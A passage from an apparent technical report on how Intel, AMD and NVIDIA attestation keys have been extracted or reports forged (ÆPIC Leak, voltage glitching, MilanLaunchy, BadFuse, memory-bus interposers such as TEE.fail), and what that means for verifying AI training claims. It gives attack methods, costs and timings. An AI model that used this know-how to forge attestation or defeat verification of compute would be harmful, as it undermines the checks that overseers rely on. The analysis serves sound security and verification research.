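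ÆPIC Leak affected Intel's tenth, eleventh and twelfth generations of Core processors, including Ice Lake and Alder Lake. Borrello and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on Ice Lake enclaves and report extracting SGX attestation keys within a few seconds. Techzine quotes them as saying that they took the sealing key used for remote attestation, which suggests they used the same route as Foreshadow and SGAxe. The most precise figures are for random encryption keys, not attestation keys. Security Affairs reports in *ÆPIC Leak is the first CPU flaw able to architecturally disclose sensitive data* that the team tried to recover 100 such keys in a single run each, and succeeded 94% of the time, in 1.35 seconds on average.

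Intel published an advisory and, SecurityWeek reported, rated the bug medium severity. That rating makes sense for most users, because the attack requires high privileges on the machine, and an intruder with those can already do great harm. The researchers told people who did not use SGX not to worry. But SGX is designed to protect against someone with those privileges, and a prover has them on every machine it owns.

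### Attacks without physical access

None of these four attacks required opening a computer or attaching a device to it. The basic form of Foreshadow ran as an ordinary program, though control of the operating system made it more reliable. The other three needed that control. In a cloud, an outsider would have to break into the host or find an accomplice on the provider's staff to get it, but the prover can get it by logging in.

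Software attacks weaken some of the protections proposed for verification. Ansari argues that governance hardware needs only to be tamper-evident, which assumes that an attack leaves marks, and the cameras that Baker and colleagues suggest would record people approaching the machines. A software attack leaves the chip and its casing unchanged, and it may leave no record in the software either. The Foreshadow team thought a victim was unlikely to detect their attack, since it leaves no traces in typical log files and an attacker with full privileges could probably alter the logs anyway. Restricting what the machine can run would be more useful. For example, the secure boot that Baker and colleagues propose might keep attack code off a chip, if the prover could not get around it.

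### The fuse keys of 2024

The keys taken in these attacks all came from enclaves, and Intel could replace them. On 26 August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the two root keys that Intel fuses into each chip with SGX. He took the Root Provisioning Key, on which remote attestation depends, and the Root Sealing Key from older Intel processors. Because of a flaw, the microcode had not cleared them properly.

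The announcement caused alarm, but the keys were not usable. Mithril Security explains that the chip stores both keys encrypted under a Global Wrapping Key built into its circuitry, and that Ermolov had only the encrypted versions. Mithril built its first product on SGX and so had a reason to reassure its customers, but it reports that Ermolov and Intel agree on this.

Mithril calls the finding a weakness, not a vulnerability, and says that no action is necessary. That seems fair for its customers, but a patient prover might be able to exploit the weakness, because every chip made from the same manufacturing mask has the same wrapping key. Anyone who found that key could decrypt the root keys of any such chip whose encrypted values they had already copied, and no update could prevent this because the fused keys cannot change. Mithril expects reading the wrapping key out of the circuitry to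 be orders of magnitude harder than reading the fuses, and considers another software flaw the more realistic danger.

The only affected processors with SGX are Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, which Intel has discontinued. A verifier can avoid the risk by refusing quotes from them, and would probably lose nothing, because nobody would train a large model on such old, low-powered chips.

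## How was AMD's secure processor made to give up its keys?

AMD keeps its attestation keys further from an attacker's software than Intel does. Intel's quoting enclave runs on the main processor and shares caches with other programs, and most of the SGX attacks exploited that sharing. AMD's secure processor, which signs the reports, is an ARM core with its own memory. The host's software can send it requests but cannot read that memory. Researchers who wanted AMD's keys therefore looked for ways to run their own code on the secure processor. They found one in 2019, another in 2021 and a third in 2026.

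### How the secure processor starts

AMD introduced the secure processor in 2013 under the name Platform Security Processor. It measures virtual machines, signs their reports, and creates the keys that encrypt each machine's memory. It also enforces the customer's policy, which sets, for example, whether the host may debug the machine.

The first program the secure processor runs, the boot ROM, is built into the chip. The others are on a flash memory chip on the motherboard, next to the firmware that starts the main processor. Whoever controls the server can rewrite them, as Shen and Qin did through its remote management controller, so the secure processor has to check each program before running it.

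The boot ROM reads AMD's public key from the flash chip, hashes it, and compares the hash with a value stored in the ROM. If they match, the ROM loads the boot loader and uses the key to check AMD's signature on it. The boot loader then loads the SEV firmware and checks its signature. This firmware signs the attestation reports. An attacker who defeats one of these checks controls everything that loads afterwards.

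AMD can update the boot loader and the SEV firmware, but the boot ROM is fixed when the chip is made, so its rules for accepting a boot loader never change.

The attacks concern different generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, which have both a Zen number and a code name.

| Generation | Code name | Endorsement key |
|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | Naples | Static (CEK) |
| Zen 2 | Rome | Static (CEK) |
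| Zen 3 | Milan | Versioned (VCEK), with the static key kept for older virtual machines |
| Zen 4 | Genoa | As for Milan |
| Zen 5 | Turin | As for Milan |

### Old firmware with a valid signature

A valid signature shows that AMD released a program, but the program may be flawed or outdated. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) exploited this on Naples chips in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*. They found a flaw in how the boot loader checked signatures and used it to load SEV firmware they had altered. Other researchers had reported similar flaws to AMD in 2018, and AMD had already released a corrected boot loader. But the boot ROM accepted any boot loader with a valid AMD signature, however old, so the team could put the flawed version back on an updated machine. Some motherboard makers' update tools accepted altered firmware images, so the attacker did not always need physical access to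 the server.

The altered firmware could read and write anywhere in the secure processor's memory. The team used it to copy the static key from each of three Naples processors. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the stolen keys, and anyone can check the signatures against the certificates AMD publishes for those chips. They also gave the keys to AMD so that it could revoke the certificates.

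With one of these keys, a cloud company could charge for SEV protection and run the customer's virtual machine on ordinary hardware. The customer would follow the certificate chain to AMD's root key, find nothing wrong, and send the key that unlocks an encrypted disk. Buhren and colleagues suggest that a company might do this just to save money. Real protection costs more to provide because encrypted virtual machines can't share identical pages of memory, as ordinary ones can.

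AMD told the researchers that no firmware update could change the boot ROM. But an update could burn fuses that make the boot ROM reject the current public key. Every program signed under that key, including the flawed boot loader, would then be useless, and AMD would have to sign new versions with another key. The team examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers to see whether AMD had done this. The latest updates still used the old key, about a year after the first reports of the flaws.

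Retiring the public key would not have been enough anyway, because a customer cannot tell which public key a remote chip enforces, and a static key copied before the change would still be valid.

The researchers concluded that testing could not guarantee flawless firmware, so the design should account for flaws. They proposed that the chip derive its endorsement key from the fused secret together with the versions of the boot loader and SEV firmware, and that only the boot ROM see the secret. AMD's versioned key follows a similar model. They also warned that the boot ROM's code should stay simple, since nobody could correct mistakes in it after AMD shipped the chips, but they thought the extra code their proposal required was manageable.

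### A voltage drop during the signature check

The versioned key limits the harm from old firmware only as long as the boot ROM rejects programs that AMD did not sign. In 2021 Buhren and colleagues, a team that included two people who co-wrote the 2019 paper, made the boot ROM accept such a program without finding any flaw in the ROM's code.

The researchers used fault injection, which means disturbing a chip so that it makes an error that an attacker can exploit. A processor that briefly receives too little voltage may get a calculation wrong or skip an instruction. The researchers replaced AMD's public key on the flash chip with their own, which the boot ROM should reject. They then briefly lowered the secure processor's voltage while it was checking the key. Usually the chip rejected the key or crashed, and they restarted it and tried again. When the voltage dropped at the right moment,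 the boot ROM accepted their key, and then any program they had signed with it.

VoltPillager, an earlier attack on Intel's SGX, also used the motherboard's voltage regulator, but it disturbed the processor while protected code was running. Buhren and colleagues disturbed AMD's secure processor during start-up, so they only had to restart it after a failed attempt and didn't need a running virtual machine.

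The special equipment was a microcontroller (about $30) and a flash programmer (about $12). Each attempt took 3.14 seconds, which allowed about 1,100 an hour. The table gives the results on each chip once the timing was settled, and the average wait they imply.

| Chip | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Implied average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7281 (Zen 1) | 18,309 | 36 | 0.197% | 27 minutes |
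| EPYC 7272 (Zen 2) | 3,467 | 6 | 0.173% | 30 minutes |
| EPYC 72F3 (Zen 3) | 4,653 | 6 | 0.129% | 41 minutes |

The paper gives average waits of 13.5 minutes for Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes for Zen 3, which do not quite match its success rates. Each of the newer chips had only six successes, so the true rates could easily be half or double those in the table. The researchers caution that successes did not come evenly over time, so they cannot state a worst case. Still, on any of these estimates the attack takes about an hour rather than weeks.

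Finding the right timing took longer. The first success on each chip came in less than six hours, and the team could prepare the Zen 3 machine in under four. In all, they made 486,695 attempts on the Zen 3 chip over about 18 days of continuous running, and 170 succeeded. Once they knew the timing for a chip, the attack ran unattended.

With their own program running, the researchers copied the boot ROM's code from all three chips and obtained the secrets behind the static keys. On the Zen 3 chip, they gave their program the version number 255, the highest possible, so the boot ROM passed it the secrets for that version. The hash chain therefore gave no protection, and they could compute the chip's versioned key for every combination of firmware versions.

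In the Zen 3 experiment, the motherboard did not officially support the chip, and the researchers report only that its secure processor started. This limitation matters less for stealing keys, which requires only the secure processor, than for reading a customer's data, which requires a working server.

The team also showed that an attacker may not need to extract the key. On a Zen 2 server, they installed SEV firmware altered to ignore a customer's ban on debugging. The change does not affect a virtual machine's measurement, so the server's reports still pass the customer's checks. A prover could therefore leave the key in a genuine chip and change the firmware that uses it.

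Buhren and colleagues reported that AMD acknowledged their findings but declined to make an official statement. AMD excludes physical attacks from its threat model, but the researchers wrote that SEV's remote attestation "must be considered broken" on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. An attacker can buy a chip, extract its key on a workbench, and use the key against a data centre they have never entered, so the data centre's guards and cameras can't prevent the extraction.

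Manufacturers could make the attack harder on future chips by adding circuits that detect abnormal voltage, as smartcards often have, and by making the boot ROM repeat its important checks so that one error would not be enough. The researchers think encrypting the link to the voltage regulator would not work, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator inside the chip would leave other ways to cause errors, such as electromagnetic pulses. All the useful measures need new circuits or new boot ROM code, so they would not protect the chips in the table.

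### A signature over encrypted firmware

In 2026, Shen and Qin obtained the root seed of a Milan processor using software alone. The earlier voltage attack required a circuit board and soldering, so a defender of SEV-SNP could say that AMD never promised to stop it. Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who controls the host's software and can rewrite the flash chip, which is within AMD's threat model. They tested their attack on EPYC 7413 processors. Its first part, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's program on the secure processor, and its second, BadFuse, uses that program to obtain the seed.

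MilanLaunchy exploits the encryption that AMD added to keep its firmware private. Buhren and colleagues found in 2021 that AMD had started to encrypt the secure processor's firmware on Zen 3 (Milan) servers, though not in the Zen 1 and Zen 2 images they examined. On Milan, the signature covers the encrypted firmware. The boot ROM checks the signature, decrypts the firmware and runs the result. The decryption key is stored on the flash chip with the firmware, but the signature does not cover it.

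An attacker can therefore leave the signed file untouched and change the key. The signature remains valid because it covers the encrypted firmware, but the new key changes what that firmware decrypts to. An older scheme, which AMD used on Zen 1, avoided this problem because its signature covered the decrypted firmware, so a false key would have caused the signature check to fail.

On Milan, AMD protected the decryption key with an authentication code that the boot ROM verifies. The secret used to verify the code can also be used to create valid codes, and it is identical in all Milan processors. Shen and Qin note that an attacker who extracts it from any one of them, by any means, can approve a false decryption key on the rest.

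Decrypting with a false key mostly gives gibberish, but Shen and Qin found that they could control the first instruction of the result, which was enough to start their own program. Finding a suitable key took a few minutes on average. Their program then completed the normal start-up, so the server ran its usual operating system. They could use ordinary memory to read whatever the secure processor disclosed.

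AMD had listed the underlying flaw in a security bulletin in November 2021, without technical details. It responded by no longer shipping encrypted firmware for Milan and by raising the boot loader's version number, starting with version 1.0.0.3 of the firmware package.

### Why AMD could not patch the boot ROM

The updated package did not repair the faulty check, because the check is in the boot ROM and an update replaces only files on the flash chip. The old encrypted firmware still has a valid AMD signature, and the boot ROM does not reject old versions, so an owner can put the old files back and use the flaw again. Shen and Qin call the flaw permanently exploitable. AMD could correct the boot ROM only in new chips.

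AMD's fix therefore relies on the versioned key and on verifiers that require a newer version. Shen and Qin agree that it worked against MilanLaunchy, which on its own gave them keys only for the lowest version.

The fix fails if an attacker running old firmware can reach the root seed, and BadFuse made that possible.

### Fuses that anyone could write

AMD records the seed in fuses, tiny elements on the chip that each store one bit. Burning a fuse permanently changes its value from 0 to 1. Each time the chip starts, the boot ROM reads the seed and then locks the fuses against reading until the power goes off. Shen and Qin confirmed that the lock works, since their attempts to read the seed returned only zeros.

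However, Shen and Qin found that the fuses holding the seed could still be written. The boot loader includes a function for burning fuses, which AMD provided so that server makers could restrict a processor to firmware they had signed, and this function could burn other fuses too.

An attacker who can burn the fuses that store the chip's secret seed can learn the seed without reading it directly. Burning a fuse changes the seed, and therefore the keys the chip derives at the next start, only if the fuse held a 0 rather than a 1. The seed has only 256 fuses, so an attacker can test them all. AMD had designed an error check for the seed that should have detected this kind of alteration, but had left it switched off.

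Shen and Qin also found a method that requires no change in voltage. Milan has an undocumented set of fuses that can hold the hash of a different public key, and if those fuses are filled, the boot ROM uses that key in place of AMD's. An attacker who writes the hash of their own key there can sign a program with the version number 255. The boot ROM then gives this program the same secrets that the voltage attack obtained in 2021.

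With either method, the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version. The 2019 paper had recommended that only the boot ROM have access to the fused secret. AMD restricted reading the secret to the boot ROM but did not restrict writing to it.

Unlike the software attacks on SGX, BadFuse leaves permanent evidence, because nobody can restore a burned fuse. Using the first method on the whole seed would turn every digit into a 1, so the chip could no longer derive its original keys. The attacker would still have those keys on another computer. The second method fills fuses that are normally empty. An inspector who tested the chip might therefore notice the attack, but a prover could prevent the test by claiming that the chip had failed and been thrown away.

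### AMD's response in 2026

Shen reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked the researchers to keep it private until 24 February, then extended the embargo to 12 May because the flaw also affected some of its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April.

AMD replied about BadFuse on 29 April, in a message that the researchers reproduce, saying that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD considered BadFuse a chain attack because the attacker would first need MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

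On 12 May, AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) described MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that the company had mitigated in 2021 and that was not possible on Milan firmware from version 1.0.0.3 onwards. The brief does not mention BadFuse.

AMD is right that BadFuse needs code already running on the secure processor and that MilanLaunchy uses a flaw disclosed in 2021. But the 2021 fix only ensured that old firmware came with old keys, and did not stop anyone from reinstalling that firmware. BadFuse defeats the fix by giving the attacker the new keys as well, so AMD's reply does not answer the researchers' main point. AMD's statement about modern firmware is also of little use to a verifier, because the owner chooses which firmware the chip runs.

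AMD may have had little else to offer for Milan chips already in use. All the remedies that Shen and Qin propose change the hardware or the boot ROM. They would block writes to the seed, make the error check mandatory and remove the option of a custom public key. They would also use the public key when deriving values from the seed, so that a chip trusting somebody else's key would produce different endorsement keys. Milan does have fuses for revoking public keys, like those that AMD described to the 2019 team, but a prover could extract the seed before running the update that burns them. AMD could have warned verifiers, who can still refuse reports from Milan chips, though refusing them has its own drawbacks and limits.

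Threadripper PRO processors have the same faulty boot ROM but no versioned key, so their users cannot tell remotely whether old firmware is running. Someone who handled such a machine before its buyer received it could have installed altered firmware. AMD recommends turning on whatever protection the machine has against unauthorised changes to the flash chip.

### Zen 4 and Zen 5

None of these three papers reports extracting a key from a Zen 4 or Zen 5 chip. Shen and Qin compared firmware samples from several generations and found that AMD had changed the design again. On Zen 4 and Zen 5 the signature still covers the encrypted firmware, but the signed header now also contains a hash of the decrypted firmware. The processor decrypts the file, hashes the result and compares that hash with the one in the header. If an attacker swaps the decryption key, the hashes differ and the firmware does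 not run.

This appears to rule out MilanLaunchy on the newer chips, though Shen and Qin base that finding on the chips' design. They ran their attacks, worked out the fuse layout and tested the write protection only on Milan, and they limit their conclusion about the seed to the first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Their work leaves open whether software on a Zen 4 or Zen 5 secure processor could write to the seed's fuses. It also leaves open how a voltage drop would affect those chips, since the 2021 experiments ended with Zen 3.

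BadFuse would first need a way to run code on the secure processor, and AMD's bulletins suggest that newer chips may have flaws that allow this. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August, reports that academic researchers found issues that could allow it under certain conditions. The bulletin covers the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which include Milan, Genoa and Turin. AMD states that the attack needs physical access and is outside its threat model, but it released fixes as an additional layer of defence, mostly in November and December 2025. AMD thanks Muyan Shen in the bulletin, which does not mention any extracted keys.

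The server maker Supermicro says in *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* that an attacker could expose the flaw again by returning to firmware from before a 2024 security patch. The 2019 team used the same weakness on Naples. On the newer chips, the versioned key should limit it as long as the seed stays secret. AMD notes that the Milan update did not change the boot loader's version number, so a verifier cannot confirm the fix by requiring a minimum boot loader version. The bulletin lists a separate platform information bit for the fix.

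AMD (2026) had also disclosed in May that some hardware registers lacked a lock, which might let a local administrator reach the chip's internal management network and run code on the secure processor. On Milan, the fuse controller is on that network too.

A hostile host can also obtain false reports without extracting a key. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a software attack that researchers confirmed on Zen 5 processors and reported to succeed every time. The secure processor must set up a table in main memory that controls which software can use each page. Fabricked diverts these writes as they cross the chip's internal connections, so the protection is never properly in place and the host can forge attestation reports. AMD has issued firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software attack on the same connections, which sends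 the secure processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The secure processor's start-up checks still pass, and the host can again forge valid reports. In both attacks the key stays inside the chip, so the forger needs a vulnerable machine, whereas someone with a Milan chip's root seed can sign reports on any computer.

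## Can an owner extract keys from fully updated servers?

Intel blocked most attacks on SGX with updates, and verifiers could then refuse quotes from machines that lacked them. In autumn 2025, researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks that no update can stop. In all three, the attacker reaches the memory bus by fitting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. This requires physical access to the server, which its owner always has.

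SGX and TDX hold Intel's attestation keys in main memory (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*), so an attacker who can read protected memory can take the keys and forge reports. AMD's secure processor has its own memory, which makes a large difference to the results below.

### Encryption that repeats itself

The processor encrypts protected data before sending it over the bus. Intel and AMD servers use deterministic encryption, so the ciphertext (the encrypted form) depends only on a secret key, the data, and the data's physical address. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus both times.

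Suppose a toy computer stores only the words YES and NO, and a program writes to address 10 four times. The last column shows a stronger method that also mixes in a counter, which changes with every write.

| Write | Value (secret) | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YES | K4 | K4 |
| 2 | NO | 9T | 7Q |
| 3 | YES | K4 | M1 |
| 4 | YES | K4 | R8 |

With deterministic encryption, an observer without the key can still see that the first, third and fourth values are equal. If the observer also knows from the program's code that it always writes YES first, they can infer that K4 means YES and 9T means NO, which gives them a dictionary for address 10. With the counter, the encrypted values don't repeat, so the observer can't build this dictionary.

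The address gives some protection. YES might become 2B at address 11, so an observer who copies the memory once cannot spot equal values in different places. An observer can exploit the weakness only by watching the same address over time.

Real memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, which have far too many possible values for a complete dictionary. A random key sitting in memory is therefore fairly safe from this method. The danger comes from data that can take only a few values, and signing software produces such data. Intel signs quotes with ECDSA, where each signature uses a fresh secret number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

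s × k = h + r × d (modulo a large prime)

Here h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. Anyone who learns k can solve for d. The software works through k a few digits at a time, picking one entry from a short table for each group of digits. An observer who can tell which entry it picked learns those digits. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that watching a single signing operation was enough to obtain an Intel attestation key.

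### Why servers use the weaker method

SGX on home PCs did have protection like that in the last column of the table. Its memory encryption engine changed the encryption with every write. It also kept a tree of check values, which let the processor detect if someone altered protected memory or restored old contents. The counters at the top of the tree stayed inside the processor, where an attacker couldn't reach them.

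The tree made it hard to protect large amounts of memory. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain the choice in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021. Cloud customers had started to put whole applications inside enclaves and needed much more protected memory. Intel could have stored more counters on the chip, which would have increased protected memory only in proportion, or added levels to the tree, each of which multiplied protected memory by eight. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to go from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048, which would have taken four more levels. Every level meant more reads from memory for each piece of data, and the tree itself took up memory that the server's owner had paid for.

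Intel removed the tree for its large servers. Without it, protecting memory added only a small encryption delay to each memory operation. Johnson and colleagues replaced some of the lost safeguards with other checks, so that hostile software still could not read or alter enclave memory.

Intel's comparison of the two designs shows that the server version does not protect integrity or prevent replay (the return of old data) when the attacker tampers with hardware. It lists confidentiality as protected, but a footnote limits this to an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once and not while the system is changing the data. The claim does not cover someone watching the bus of a running server. Intel had described the weakness four years before anyone published these attacks.

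### WireTap and Battering RAM

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access could watch the memory addresses an enclave used, which the processor did not encrypt, and use the pattern to break the enclave's confidentiality. That work left the impression that such attacks required a lot of money. Chuang and colleagues cite its setup as costing about $170,000.

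WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, lowered the price to under $1,000. The team monitored the memory bus of an Intel server running SGX with DDR4, an older memory standard, and built a dictionary of the kind described above. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the team extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes. The team used the key to forge quotes that passed Intel's DCAP Quote Verification Library, which many verifiers use to check quotes.

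The team tried the key on four blockchain networks. These networks are a fairly close parallel to verifying training claims, because anyone can supply a machine and each owner may profit from cheating, so the network relies on attestation to keep owners honest. The researchers used a forged quote to join the test version of one of them, Secret Network, and received the secret from which it derives its keys. They advised such projects against "allowing arbitrary entities to join as trusted nodes", meaning that the networks should stop trusting a stranger's machine just because it has a valid quote.

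Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that interferes with the memory bus instead of only reading its traffic. The interposer made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing. Johnson and colleagues had recognised the danger of aliases inside the protected area but found no hardware they could add to detect them while the server ran. Intel's firmware checks for aliases once, at start-up, but according to Shen and Qin, such a check does not catch an interposer of this kind. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

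On Intel machines, Battering RAM could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. It also affected AMD's SEV-SNP, where Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes the result as false attestation. Unlike the theft of an AMD key, this attack makes a genuine chip sign an untrue report, as does the Fabricked attack on AMD's internal connections.

### A stolen key from an UpToDate machine

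Both of these attacks used DDR4, but TEE.fail attacked DDR5, the current standard, in October 2025, so a verifier can't avoid such attacks by accepting only newer servers. Chuang and colleagues, who included members of the WireTap team, built the DDR5 interposer, again for under $1,000 and with second-hand equipment that hobbyists can buy. They tested it on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 EPYC. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security announcement, lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

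On the Intel machine, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, on which SGX and TDX both depend. They used it to certify their own quoting keys, and could then sign quotes on any processor, including one without TDX.

Intel's checking process also gives each machine a status. The best status, UpToDate, means that the machine has the security fixes Intel currently expects. The attacked machine had this status, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the team forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements that verified as UpToDate. A strict verifier could have required the latest firmware and the best status, followed the certificate chain to Intel's root key, and found nothing wrong. It would have caught the forgery only by comparing the measurements with those of approved software, and a forger could have passed that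 check too by copying the approved values.

After SGAxe, Intel could release new microcode, raise the security version and let verifiers reject the old keys. Intel could raise the version here too, and each processor would derive a new Provisioning Certification Key, but the owner could extract that key as well because it would pass through the same memory under the same encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update.

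Intel's containment still ties each key to one machine, which would stop a small forger from pretending to own a large cluster but is less of an obstacle to a company that really owns one. According to the same forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, one set of equipment could get through a thousand servers in a little over ten days. The real work would be slower, since somebody has to open each server and fit the interposer, but a large prover could afford the labour.

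The researchers also used the stolen key to attack a test instance of BuilderNet, an Ethereum project that uses TDX. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. In another demonstration, they presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own.

### What TEE.fail obtained on AMD

The AMD result was narrower than the Intel one. Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading even the encrypted contents of a confidential virtual machine. AMD added it after earlier attacks in which hostile software looked for repeated ciphertexts. The feature doesn't stop someone with a physical connection to the bus from reading the ciphertexts, so Chuang and colleagues could look for repeats again.

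They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code is designed to run in constant time, meaning that its timing does not depend on the secret, but this doesn't help against an observer who recognises the values themselves.

These keys belonged to the customer's software. The team did not obtain the chip's endorsement key or root seed, and the experiment did not let them sign AMD reports for nonexistent machines. This attack therefore gives a verifier no reason to think that Zen 5 attestation keys have leaked, whereas the attack on the Intel machine extracted the attestation key itself.

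A training receipt could still be at risk on AMD, depending on its design. A chip signs only a short report, so designers often have the software in the virtual machine create its own key pair, put a hash of the public key in the report's free field, and sign everything that follows with the private key. Sakurai describes connections built this way and notes that an attacker can defeat them if the software's private key leaks. If a training program signed its logs or final hashes this way, a prover who took the private key from memory could sign false ones, and they would verify against the genuine AMD report. Having the secure processor sign the final hashes directly would avoid this weakness.

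Chuang and colleagues showed the same problem on Intel with Secret Network. They extracted the key that one node's enclave held for the network, without extracting the attestation keys, and used it to get the network's master key. Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented this.

### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD both responded that their products' security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against attackers with physical capabilities. It referred to the 2021 paper and said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. After TEE.fail, Intel said its position had not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)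 describes the attack and says the company plans no mitigations.

As a partial measure, Intel suggested an encryption mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that adds an integrity check. Intel says this mode can provide additional protection against attacks that use aliases. The check detects changed data, so it should do little against WireTap or TEE.fail, where the interposer only reads memory traffic, and Intel does not claim otherwise.

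The vendors' position is reasonable for a large cloud company. According to the forum post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An intruder would have to get equipment past all of this, attach it to a live server and leave unnoticed. An employee with brief access is a more plausible threat, but he would risk prison, and his employer has strong reasons to stop him.

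The position has a gap even in the cloud, because a quote doesn't show where a machine is. Someone can extract a key at home and use it to pose as a guarded data centre. Intel implicitly accepts this in its reply by telling verifiers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. Several blockchain projects have since started to check a machine's location or owner as well as its quote.

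The reply does not help a verifier when the prover owns the servers, because the guards work for the prover and would let its engineers in. Certificates of ownership have the same problem. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a list of its own machines to show that a trustworthy party controls them, but Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to those machines.

Physical attacks are easier to watch for than the software attacks on SGX, because somebody has to open a server, and the cameras that Baker and colleagues propose could record it. But a prover could extract keys before the cameras are installed. Unlike BadFuse, the interposer probably leaves no mark on the chip for a later inspector to find, because it sits outside the processor and can be removed.

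### Prospects for a fix

As of early October 2026, neither company seems to have announced that it will stop using deterministic memory encryption. Sakurai, writing in September, thinks waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic, and notes that the home version of SGX resisted this kind of attack but Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future, and say encryption that is both strong and fast enough for a terabyte of memory needs more research.

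Intel's next large server processor, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of Intel's conference talk, mentions a memory encryption engine that covers both kinds of memory the chip can use, but no change in how it encrypts. A conference slide might not include such a detail, so this is weak evidence either way.

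Protecting the attestation key alone should be much easier than protecting a terabyte of memory. Intel could keep the key and the calculations that use it inside the processor, roughly as AMD does, and leave the rest of memory as it is. An interposer on the memory bus could then not collect the Provisioning Certification Key, though it could still collect keys that belong to the customer's software. This would need new hardware or at least a different design for Intel's enclaves, and AMD's experience with Milan shows that a separate processor has its own weaknesses.

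## Does a forger need a key from the AI accelerator itself?

A forger with a stolen Intel or AMD processor key, like those in the previous sections, usually doesn't need to extract a key from the accelerator too. Most AI training uses accelerators, which are chips built to do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel. The most common are NVIDIA's GPUs, and recent ones have their own attestation keys, which the attacks on the memory bus did not reach. But a genuine GPU will sign a report at the request of whoever controls its computer, and a remote verifier can't tell from the report which virtual machine the GPU was working for.

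### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

NVIDIA publishes few details of the H100's design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how it works from NVIDIA's patents and open-source driver code and from their own experiments.

When NVIDIA makes a GPU, it burns a permanent Device Identity Key into the chip's fuses. Each time the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the Attestation Key, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The GPU signs its attestation reports with this second key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it.

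The GPU's attestation key changes with the firmware, as in DICE, the model that Buhren and colleagues recommended for AMD's chips. The identity key is more like Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, because a thief who had the identity key could certify new attestation keys in that GPU's name, even after a firmware update.

The certificate chain contains five certificates. The GPU supplies the Attestation Certificate and the Device Identity Certificate, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the Provisioner, Model and Root certificates. The verifier replaces the Root Certificate with its own copy and checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. This check matters because the certificates practically never expire. In a sample result published by Intel (2026), the expiry date for the GPU's chain is 31 December 9999.

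If the chain is valid, the verifier requests a report. The GPU includes the verifier's nonce in the report before signing it, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier downloads the expected values from NVIDIA and compares them with the records.

A passing report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU was running approved firmware in confidential mode when it received the nonce. It covers neither the model nor the training data. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of H100s on Google's cloud by the security company CENSUS, points out that the report does not cover the driver either. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but a malicious driver could still interfere with the encryption between the processor and the GPU,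 so the verifier has to check the driver through the processor's attestation.

### Why the verifier depends on the processor

The GPU and its driver in the confidential virtual machine establish a shared secret and derive from it the keys that encrypt the commands and data passing between them. An H100 uses 44 such keys. Software in the virtual machine requests a report from the GPU and checks it before sending any work. In Cocoon's *GPU Confidential Computing*, for example, this check runs while the virtual machine starts, and the machine does not boot if the GPU fails.

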